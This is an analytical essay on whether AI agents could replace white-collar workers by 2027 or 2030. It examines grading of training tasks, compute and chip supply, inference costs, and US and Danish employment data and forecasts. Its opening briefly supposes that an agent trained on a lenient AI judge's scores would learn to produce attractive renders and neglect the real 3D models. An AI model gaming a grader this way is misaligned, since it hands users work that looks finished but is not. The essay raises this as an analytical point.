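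Labs can use rubrics to score much of the work that simple tests can't, but the model that applies them can be too lenient, as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index was. An agent trained on that judge's scores would probably have learned to make attractive pictures of bathrooms and neglect the underlying 3D models.

For a large occupation, a lab could afford to pay people to grade every attempt. The accounting programme imagined earlier would produce 320 attempts per task. At ten minutes each, grading them would take 53 hours and cost about $2,400 at an average accountant's wage. Grading the attempts at all 100,000 tasks would take about 2,600 accountants a year and raise the cost of the programme from $470 million to about $710 million. The accountants would still miss errors that take more than ten minutes to find.

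Where experts can do a job well but can't write a reliable rule for scoring it, labs can train models on examples of good work. Barber and Denain found that labs already do this when a good example is easier to get than a good grader. A model trained this way may not get much better than the people it copies, but that matters less for a drop-in worker, which only has to match a competent new hire.

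Labs can also turn the work that customers give their agents into new training tasks. Cursor, which makes programming tools, can do this with its users' data. A client's correction can reveal a fault that no rubric mentioned, although it may arrive months later. But this works best for jobs where AI is already useful. If agents are still too unreliable for firms to let them handle insurance claims, labs get few corrections from that work and have to pay for the first training tasks themselves.

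## Whether there is enough compute to train and run AI workers

Once a lab has its training tasks, it needs chips to train a model on them, and its customers need many more chips to run the finished model all day. If algorithms stopped improving, much of the remaining progress would also have to come from more compute. Compute has been growing fast enough for that, but the fastest part of the growth probably can't last until 2030.

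### How long training can outgrow the chip supply

The compute that labs use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Since 2024, the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year.

The usual unit of computing power for AI is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and that perhaps 16 million were running.

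The compute used for training can grow faster than the chip supply for a while because the leading labs use only part of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its own in each of the previous two years. If the two companies started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2029. Their growth has to slow before then unless the world's stock grows faster.

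The same limit applies to a single training run. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so if Hyperion ran at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it could train a model with 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 50 times what xAI used for Grok 4 in July 2025, and close to what is needed for training compute to keep growing fivefold a year. To stay on that trend until May 2030, a lab would need about 160 million H100-equivalents for one run of the same length, or eight times the total sold by the end of 2025.

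### Money, electricity and chips

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more than their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that the combined investment of these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

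They can borrow the difference, and a case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Continuing to increase spending every year will be harder. On the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the big companies will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, so for sales of new compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year and reach $4.7 trillion in 2030. Fourfold annual growth would require $19 trillion that year, more than half of what the US economy now produces in a year.

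If spending levelled off at $1 trillion, the stock of computing power would still grow, because companies would keep adding better chips to the ones they had. If sales grew 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027 and spending then stayed flat, the world would have about 450 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, compared with about 870 million at the current growth rate.

Those chips need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Each gigawatt supported about 40% more computing than a year earlier. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the 2029 stock of chips would draw roughly 130 to 250 gigawatts, compared with about 20 at the end of 2025. Utilities would have to find that power and connect it to the data centers.

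Chip production may limit compute sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC, the main manufacturer, increased its packaging capacity about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But the memory maker Micron expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, although manufacturers are giving AI data centres priority.

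Building time matters much more for Douglas's early date than for his later one. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so around the time of his forecast companies had to start most of the large sites that will be running in May 2027. Sites they start in early 2028 can still be running by May 2030.

### Douglas's worry about inference

Labs train and run models on largely the same chips. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training. If a lab with that split raised inference to 80%, the share left for research and training would fall from 50% to 20%, which would cancel a year of compute growth at the industry's rate. Running many AI workers could therefore slow the training of better ones, at least until the revenue from them paid for more chips.

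In the May 2025 interview, Patel asked whether people were underrating this problem. He said the world had 10 million H100-equivalents then and would have 100 million by 2028, and he cited estimates that one H100 does as much computation as a human brain. That would allow 100 million AI workers in 2028, and he presumed that people would want more.

In another estimate, Douglas guessed that an H100 could produce 1,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion weights. Patel mentioned a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second. At those rates, if a model's tokens are worth as much as a person's, one chip would match 100 people and 100 million chips would match 10 billion. Douglas still thought it "highly likely we get dramatically inference bottlenecked in 2027 and 2028", because chipmakers would need time to respond to demand. He expected the bottleneck to delay progress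 only briefly.

By 2026 there were signs that he was right about the shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a given model was growing 3.4-fold. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the long contexts that agents build up, Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell, could produce only about 500 million. Programmers alone might therefore use all of that capacity, leaving none for other white-collar work. The price of renting an AI chip also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

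Token counts can exaggerate the strain on compute, though. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, agents used five times as many tokens as people did in August 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that over 85% of the agents' tokens were earlier text that the model was rereading. Rereading takes much less compute than processing new text, although the system still has to hold the earlier text in memory.

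Forecasts of demand also differ widely. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) projects that agents will raise token use 24-fold by 2030. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would grow 24-fold in about two years and seven months, so the shortage would pass. Goldman Sachs expected chips to stay scarce for 12 to 18 months from May 2026, which would take the shortage into 2027. If demand kept growing tenfold a year, supply would fall further behind every year and providers would have to ration tokens by price.

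### How many AI workers the chips could run

The number of AI workers that could run at once is

chips × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 ÷ tokens per hour of human work.

Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell processors by the end of 2025. They made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so assuming that all of them would be used for office work is generous. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens they could produce with Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, and checked its method against real tests. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

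The low case also allows for a larger model. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If half of that price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, the model takes about 3.75 times as much compute to run.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Text the model reads per request | 128,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
| Computing per token, relative to Kimi K2.6 | 3.75 | 1 |
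| Tokens per second per chip | 39 | 1,765 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 100,000 |
| AI workers at once | 480,000 | 216 million |

The United States has roughly 50 million office workers, counting managers, engineers, programmers, lawyers, and finance and clerical staff. In the low case, the compute could run enough AI workers to match about 1% of that number, and in the high case, more than four times that number. Chips can also run on nights and weekends, so if the work could be spread across those hours, each AI worker would work as many hours as about four people on a 40-hour week.

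The high case is closer to reality on request length. In the real coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), requests averaged about 27,000 tokens, though some reached 131,000. The number of tokens used per hour of work is much less certain, because the estimate comes from software tasks and an older model. An agent that checks its own work, or has a second agent criticise it, would use more.

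A cruder estimate, from the blogger caseymilkweed's *Compute as People*, falls in between. It estimates that an H100 takes half an hour to do an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. Forty per cent of the 2025 chip stock would then equal 16 million workers, about a third of the US total. All these figures describe how much work the chips could do if the model were good enough, so they aren't forecasts of how many people AI will replace.

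### What an hour of AI work costs

Each AI worker also has to be cheaper than a person. The calculation behind the Apple figure implies that Claude Opus 4.7 costs about $60 per million output tokens, including the cost of everything it reads, and Kimi K2.6 about $12. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million output tokens, it would cost $6 to $60 with Opus and $1.20 to $12 with Kimi. The average US accountant earns about $46 an hour, so even Opus is usually cheaper, except perhaps on work that needs a lot of tokens.

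Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per attempt and a 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, so each success cost up to $950, compared with an average freelancer's fee of about $633. With the same budget, Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate would lower the maximum to about $360 per success. These are upper limits because an agent doesn't always spend its whole budget, but they leave out the cost of checking the work.

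The price of running AI models has been falling so fast that such comparisons soon go out of date. For a fixed level of performance, it has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better chips increase computing power per dollar 1.49-fold a year, which explains only 18% of the slowest fall and 6% of the fastest on a logarithmic scale.

However, raw computing power understates how much new chips help agents, because agents also need fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, says that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Adjusting for this difference raises the chips' share to about 44% of the slowest fall in cost and 14% of the fastest. Most of the rest probably came from better models and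 better software for running them, and some from competition between sellers.

If algorithms stopped improving, much of that remainder would end, though labs could still use better data to make small models more capable, and engineers could tune existing software. With cheaper chips alone, the hour of work that costs $60 would cost about $15 by May 2030. That is well below an accountant's wage, so a stall would slow the fall in prices but wouldn't make the AI too expensive unless a shortage kept chip prices high.

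The harder problem is that if algorithms stopped improving, labs would depend more on larger models, which cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla formula, a lab with 2.5 times as much training compute should make its model about 1.5 times as large. If training compute grew that much every year, the larger models would cancel out the savings from cheaper chips, and a token from the best model would cost about the same in 2030 as it does now. If training compute grew fivefold each year, the cost per token would rise by about 40% a year. Labs can limit running costs by putting the extra compute into reinforcement learning or into training a smaller model for longer, but they would still have to trade some capability for lower costs.

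### What more compute could deliver by 2027 and 2030

The table extends the low and high cases from the end of 2025, with inference capacity growing 3.4-fold a year. In the second and fourth rows, the model also becomes 1.5 times as large each year.

| AI workers at once | May 2027 | May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low case, same model | 2.7 million | 105 million |
| Low case, larger model each year | 1.5 million | 17 million |
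| High case, same model | 1.2 billion | 47 billion |
| High case, larger model each year | 670 million | 7.7 billion |

Growth of 3.4-fold may be hard to sustain. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's move from the H200 chip to the GB300 multiplied each chip's agent capacity by eight, but the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2. In a test with a newer Kimi model, the GB300 produced about half as many tokens as Epoch AI's hardware model predicted. If investment also levelled off in 2027, the 2030 figures would fall by roughly half.

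Epoch AI separately calculates that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that users accept, produces 126,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, those agents would do the work of 4 million to 215 million people. But programmers, researchers and customers in other countries would be competing for the same chips, so Douglas was probably right that compute would limit the use of AI workers in 2027. Firms would give AI workers the most valuable work first.

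More compute also can't improve the models much by May 2027. If methods froze now, even fivefold yearly growth would only about double training compute by then, enough to make METR's time horizon about 1.4 times as long. A model that isn't nearly ready to do an office job today would need something besides more compute to be ready by then.

If training compute grew at the rate of chip sales, it would increase about 22-fold by May 2030, making the time horizon about four times as long. If labs somehow kept up the fivefold trend, compute would increase 240-fold and the time horizon would be about twelve times as long. Even in the low case, there would then be enough AI workers for about a third of US office jobs using a larger model, or for all of them using today's. A shortage of chips could still keep AI out of work that is low-paid or uses many tokens in 2030, but it is unlikely to be the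 main reason if people still do most office work.

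## What has happened to white-collar employment so far

The US has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, leaving about 31.9 million, while other kinds of work have gained 4.4 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 1.5 million more of these jobs, or nearly 5%. The paper defines white-collar work more narrowly than the earlier figure of 50 million office workers does. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

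Layoffs seem to explain little of this. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that Americans filed 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the week of Thanksgiving 2026, the fewest since 1969, though the holiday probably reduced the number a bit. Unemployment was 4% in November, even though employers unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

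The official payroll figures sort jobs by industry, so they don't show how many programmers or customer service staff are employed. Employment in the closest category, professional and business services, was 22.48 million in September 2026, 123,000 more than a year earlier (Richter, 2026, *Where Are the Jobs?*). But that category includes rubbish collectors and leaves out programmers at banks, whose jobs count as finance. Researchers who study particular occupations use payroll companies' records, household surveys and government registers, and they have reached different conclusions.

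### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 million and 5 million people full-time each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later.

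They ranked occupations by how exposed they are to AI, using a rating in which a task scores 1 if a language model alone could let people do it twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. They divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The affected jobs included software development and customer support. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the full sample.

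Employers mostly didn't fire young workers in exposed jobs, but they hired fewer of them. The rate at which people left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among the young it fell at least as much in the exposed ones. Hiring may not explain everything, though, because the researchers mention a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

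Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers had fallen most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over to AI rather than working on them with it. They measured this using Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to a government list of job tasks and classifies each conversation by type of use. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over went with a fall in employment of about 10% for workers aged 22 to 25 and under 1% for those over 50. Collaborative use went with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. A general slump in office hiring is hard to accept as the explanation, because there is no obvious reason it would track how people use Claude.

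The gap has not widened faster as AI has improved. It reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out, which is about 5.6 percentage points a year. Over the next 11 months, while agents became far more capable, it grew by 4 points, or about 4.4 a year, though the figures are rounded and the slowdown may not be real. Either employers take a long time to respond to better AI, or something other than AI accounts for part of the gap.

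### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for disruption in the mix of occupations. Its measure, the dissimilarity index, is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(then)|,

where *s*ᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of all workers. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers describe a largely stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) notes that this had begun before AI was common at work. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

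The index would detect a broad shift out of office work, but it is poor at detecting smaller changes. Suppose 2% of workers are in customer service, AI eliminates a quarter of those jobs, and everyone affected finds other work. *D* rises by only half a percentage point, which ordinary movement between occupations could easily hide. The index also can't detect a firm replacing junior programmers with senior ones, because it counts both as programmers.

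Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours before and after chatbots arrived, for both workers and workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs, which is the most direct challenge to the American results on young workers.

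The Danish data are precise, but they end before agents were much use at work. Comparing workplaces that adopt chatbots with those that don't could also miss an effect on both, for example if every employer grew cautious about hiring juniors. Humlum and Vestergaard did find that employers had reorganised tasks and that chatbot users were moving into better-paid occupations where the tools were more relevant, though too few moved to affect average earnings.

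In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's economists introduced their own measure of exposure to AI. It counts a task only if a language model could do it and people use Claude for it at work, with full weight for automated use and half weight for assistance. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered. National household survey data showed that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT came out.

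Their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers, so a white-collar version of the Great Recession, with these workers' unemployment rate doubling from 3% to 6%, would be obvious. But the survey assigns unemployed people to their previous occupation, so a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. The economists therefore also measured how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they started jobs in exposed occupations had averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a drop only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

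Other researchers also find the change in hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined national surveys with measures of AI exposure and adoption, and found that job-finding and job-switching fell more among workers with high exposure. The workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) says demand for new employees in the most exposed occupations has dropped 36% relative to the least exposed since November 2022. It also found that headcount had grown 27% at companies that adopted AI successfully, but growing companies may be more likely to adopt it.

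The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. The job site Indeed found that advertised pay had risen 5.7% more in jobs exposed to AI than in others since ChatGPT's release, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). That gap shrank to 2.4% when Indeed compared the same job titles at the same seniority. Part of the apparent rise therefore reflects a shift toward advertising senior jobs, which fits with weaker hiring of juniors.

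### How a small effect can look large

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a small fall in total employment can be a large fall for a small group. Suppose AI lets a firm cut its staff by 1%, and the firm does this entirely by hiring fewer young people. If young people were 5% of its staff, their number falls by 20%.

The ADP figures are about this size. Workers aged 22 to 25 were less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. The difference between an 11% fall and a 10% rise is 21 points, so the missing jobs come to at most

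10% × 57% × 21% ≈ 1.2%

of the sample's employment in November 2022. A survey of all ages could easily miss that.

Americans thought AI was saving them 2.2% of their working hours, which by the earlier calculation would change employment by only about 1% in either direction. Neither the Danish study nor Yale's index could reliably detect a change that small. Their null results are therefore good evidence against large job losses, but we can learn little from them about whether AI has begun to have a small effect.

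The estimated decline also depends on the data. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young people in the most exposed group fell 13 points relative to the least exposed group. In the government survey, it fell only 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

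In office industries (professional services, information and finance), though, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. Some of that result may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. If the result is real, some of the young people whom banks and software companies didn't hire may have found similar work in hospitals, schools and government offices.

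Studies also measure exposure to AI differently, but that seems to matter less than which age group they cover and which data they use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for young workers with five other measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

### What else could have reduced hiring

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because of when it was released. The US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies had just finished hiring far more people than they needed. Either could have reduced the hiring of young office workers even without AI.

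Interest rates don't explain the ADP results very well. Jobs sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. When the researchers adjusted for this sensitivity, the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the sensitivity measure is based on data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms.

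Over-hiring is a better explanation for technology companies than for other employers. The ADP gap is about the same without computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms. But the pandemic favoured exposed jobs in general, since people could do many of them from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. Relative employment was back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 need a different explanation.

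Offshoring could explain part of the weaker junior hiring, because a job that someone can do from home in Ohio may also be possible from Manila. Remote work might also make it harder to train beginners. Economists using online profiles and job advertisements found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker junior hiring. Remote work did not account for much of it in the ADP data, where the gap appeared even in jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

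Education is the most serious problem for the claim that AI caused the fall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall shrank from 18 points to 9 and became only weakly significant. They don't know which figure is closer to the truth. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are best at knowledge that people can learn from books, so AI should affect graduate occupations most. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure.

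*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found AI wasn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. AI could still be one of several causes, which is probably also the best reading of the ADP data. The researchers call their findings early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

### Hiring inside an AI company

Anthropic is an extreme case, because its staff have better access to AI agents than almost anyone else and a strong reason to use them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, employees directed six hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Over the same period, junior positions fell as a share of the company's technical hiring, and managers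 came to value judgment more and technical skill less.

The time needed to read the agents' output has also become a limit. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they now spend time building tools to monitor them. If other firms follow Anthropic, entry-level jobs will be harder to find long before companies can do without experienced staff. But a fast-growing AI company has far more new work to give people than an insurer or an accounting firm does, so AI may threaten jobs elsewhere more than Anthropic's experience suggests.

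### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026), compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. The 2026 cuts blamed on AI were about a fifth of the 692,510 that employers announced for any reason in those 11 months (Folha de Pernambuco, *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*).

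The best-known case is the payments company Block, which announced in February that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams to do more. In November, two employers outside technology, the household products maker Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, also linked large cuts to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, told Marketplace that most companies blaming AI for cuts had until then been technology companies, so the trend could be spreading. Insurers are a more relevant example for office work than software firms because they employ many people to process claims.

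There is good reason to doubt the totals, though, because nobody checks the reason a company gives, and many companies combine the use of AI with ordinary cost-cutting. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 would probably rather blame AI than admit it. The monthly numbers also vary widely. In May, employers attributed 38,579 of their 97,006 announced cuts to AI, according to CME Group (2026), but in October they attributed only 1,265. In November the number rose to 20,992, out of the total of 75,321 given by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so a few big announcements and changing fashions in how companies explain layoffs are more likely causes of the variation.

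Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If AI was adding to layoffs, cuts for other reasons fell by much more than AI added. Companies may also have attributed some cuts to AI that they would otherwise have explained differently.

The count of announced layoffs is a poor measure of displacement. It includes layoffs that companies may never carry out, and it leaves out jobs that firms decide not to fill. According to the ADP study, most of the effect on young workers has come from firms not filling jobs.

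Meta's Project OT was meant to create smaller teams supported by AI, some of them possibly much smaller. Business Today reports that Meta scaled back parts of the project after employees resisted it and concerns arose about productivity, reliability and security. This shows that a company with its own AI models and plenty of engineers can misjudge how many people it will still need, but it doesn't prove that AI couldn't do the work.

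### How far behind the technology the figures are

Almost all the evidence so far is about AI used as an assistant. Anthropic's Peter McCrory wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (2026) that AI did not systematically handle every task in any job. The ADP records end in June, before the release of the models that raised the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index from 8.3% to 41.3%. The employment figures therefore can't yet show what happens when firms can buy AI that comes close to doing a worker's whole job.

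Douglas's forecast doesn't require any particular number of job losses, but Fortune's version of it does. If the "drop in white-collar workers" were a fifth of the 31.9 million jobs by May 2030, about 6.4 million jobs would have to go in roughly three and a half years. A drop of that size is close to the 21.5% fall in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, as described in Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. In the previous three and a half years, 700,000 jobs went, and AI caused only some of those losses. The average pace would have to be about nine times as fast. To lose 6.4 million jobs by May 2027, employers would have to cut more than a million a month, starting now.

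Employment could fall that much by 2030 without mass layoffs. If 15% of office workers left their jobs each year and employers replaced only half of them, employment would fall by 7.5% a year, or 23% by May 2030. New unemployment claims might stay low for much of that time, because people looking for a first job would be hurt most.

The same arithmetic explains why employment responds slowly even after employers change their behaviour. Suppose a fraction *d* of workers leaves an occupation each year, and hiring used to replace them exactly. If hiring then falls by a fraction *h* and stays there, employment after *t* years will be lower by

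*h* × (1 − e^(−*dt*)).

The table uses Anthropic's estimate of a 14% drop in hiring. The first column of results is for a stable occupation, and the second is for a group with high turnover, such as workers aged 22 to 25, who leave the group when they turn 26 even if they keep their jobs.

| Years since hiring fell by 14% | Fall in employment, 15% leave each year | Fall in employment, 50% leave each year |
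|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 10.9% |

The departure rates are guesses, but they show why a decline would appear first among the young even if employers cut hiring equally at every age. In a stable occupation, the decline would take about a year to reach the 2% that the Danish study could detect.

Employers also need time to react to a new technology before any of this begins. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in Anthropic's data, hiring of young people into exposed jobs visibly weakened in 2024, a year or more later. Researchers then have to wait for the records. The August 2026 update of the ADP study used data only two months old, but the Danish paper of March 2026 used records that ended 15 months earlier.

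New AI capabilities probably take one to two years to affect payroll data for young workers, and two to four years for whole occupations. If a drop-in worker went on sale in May 2027, its effect would probably become visible in entry-level employment between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and in whole occupations between 2029 and 2031. The lag could be shorter if drop-in workers need little reorganisation, or if many companies copy Block and cut half their staff at once. But employment figures could look fairly normal in May 2030 even if the technology Douglas predicted had been available for a year or more.

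## What forecasters expect and how their forecasts are faring

Employment figures trail the technology by a year or more, so anyone planning for 2030 has to rely partly on forecasts. One prominent forecaster thinks half of entry-level office jobs could be gone by then, while others expect total US employment to fall by about 1%. Tawil attributes such differences to how many things a forecaster has to guess, including how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms will adopt it and how well it can replace people. Some of the forecasts are compatible, because one is about what AI will be able to do and another is about how many people will have jobs.

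### Predictions from AI companies

The best-known prediction of job losses is Dario Amodei's. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment might reach 20%, but he gave no probability. Whether those jobs disappear depends on how widely employers adopt AI as well as on what it can do. According to eWeek, Amodei wanted governments and other AI companies to start preparing.

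In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. His forecast is only about capability.

An essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, drew more than 50 million views on X the same month. Shumer wrote that lawyers, accountants and analysts would go through what programmers had just experienced within one to five years, and probably less. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, replied that programming is a poor guide to other professions because code is much easier to check. Human experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time when they judged AI's work on GDPval. Kahn also thinks that as errors become rarer, the people checking for them will pay less attention. But he expects AI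 to transform office work by 2029, so he and Shumer disagree mainly about whether AI will work alone.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported. He uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. He called the number provisional.

### How a bank arrived at 24 million jobs

JPMorgan Wealth Management's figure of 24 million jobs lost worldwide over five years starts from how much companies might spend on AI. According to *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026), the bank supposes that this spending reaches about $2.4 trillion a year by the early 2030s and that half of it replaces labour. Rai, in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*, adds that the AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces. The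 calculation is then

$2.4 trillion × ½ = $1.2 trillion spent on AI that replaces people,

$1.2 trillion ÷ ½ = $2.4 trillion of pay replaced,

$2.4 trillion ÷ 24 million = $100,000 per job.

A wage of $100,000 is close to the US average for accountants, but far above what most office workers earn in countries such as India. If the jobs paid $50,000 on average, the same $1.2 trillion would replace 48 million of them. The price of AI matters even more. If AI cost a tenth as much as the workers, $1.2 trillion would replace 120 million jobs at $100,000 each, although firms might then spend less on it.

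The bank puts the losses at 1.3% of the world's knowledge workers a year. In its scenario where two-thirds of the losses are in the United States, about 16 million Americans would lose their jobs or never get one, roughly a third of the country's 50 million office workers. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* reports that job losses would approach the annual rate of the Great Recession and last five years instead of two.

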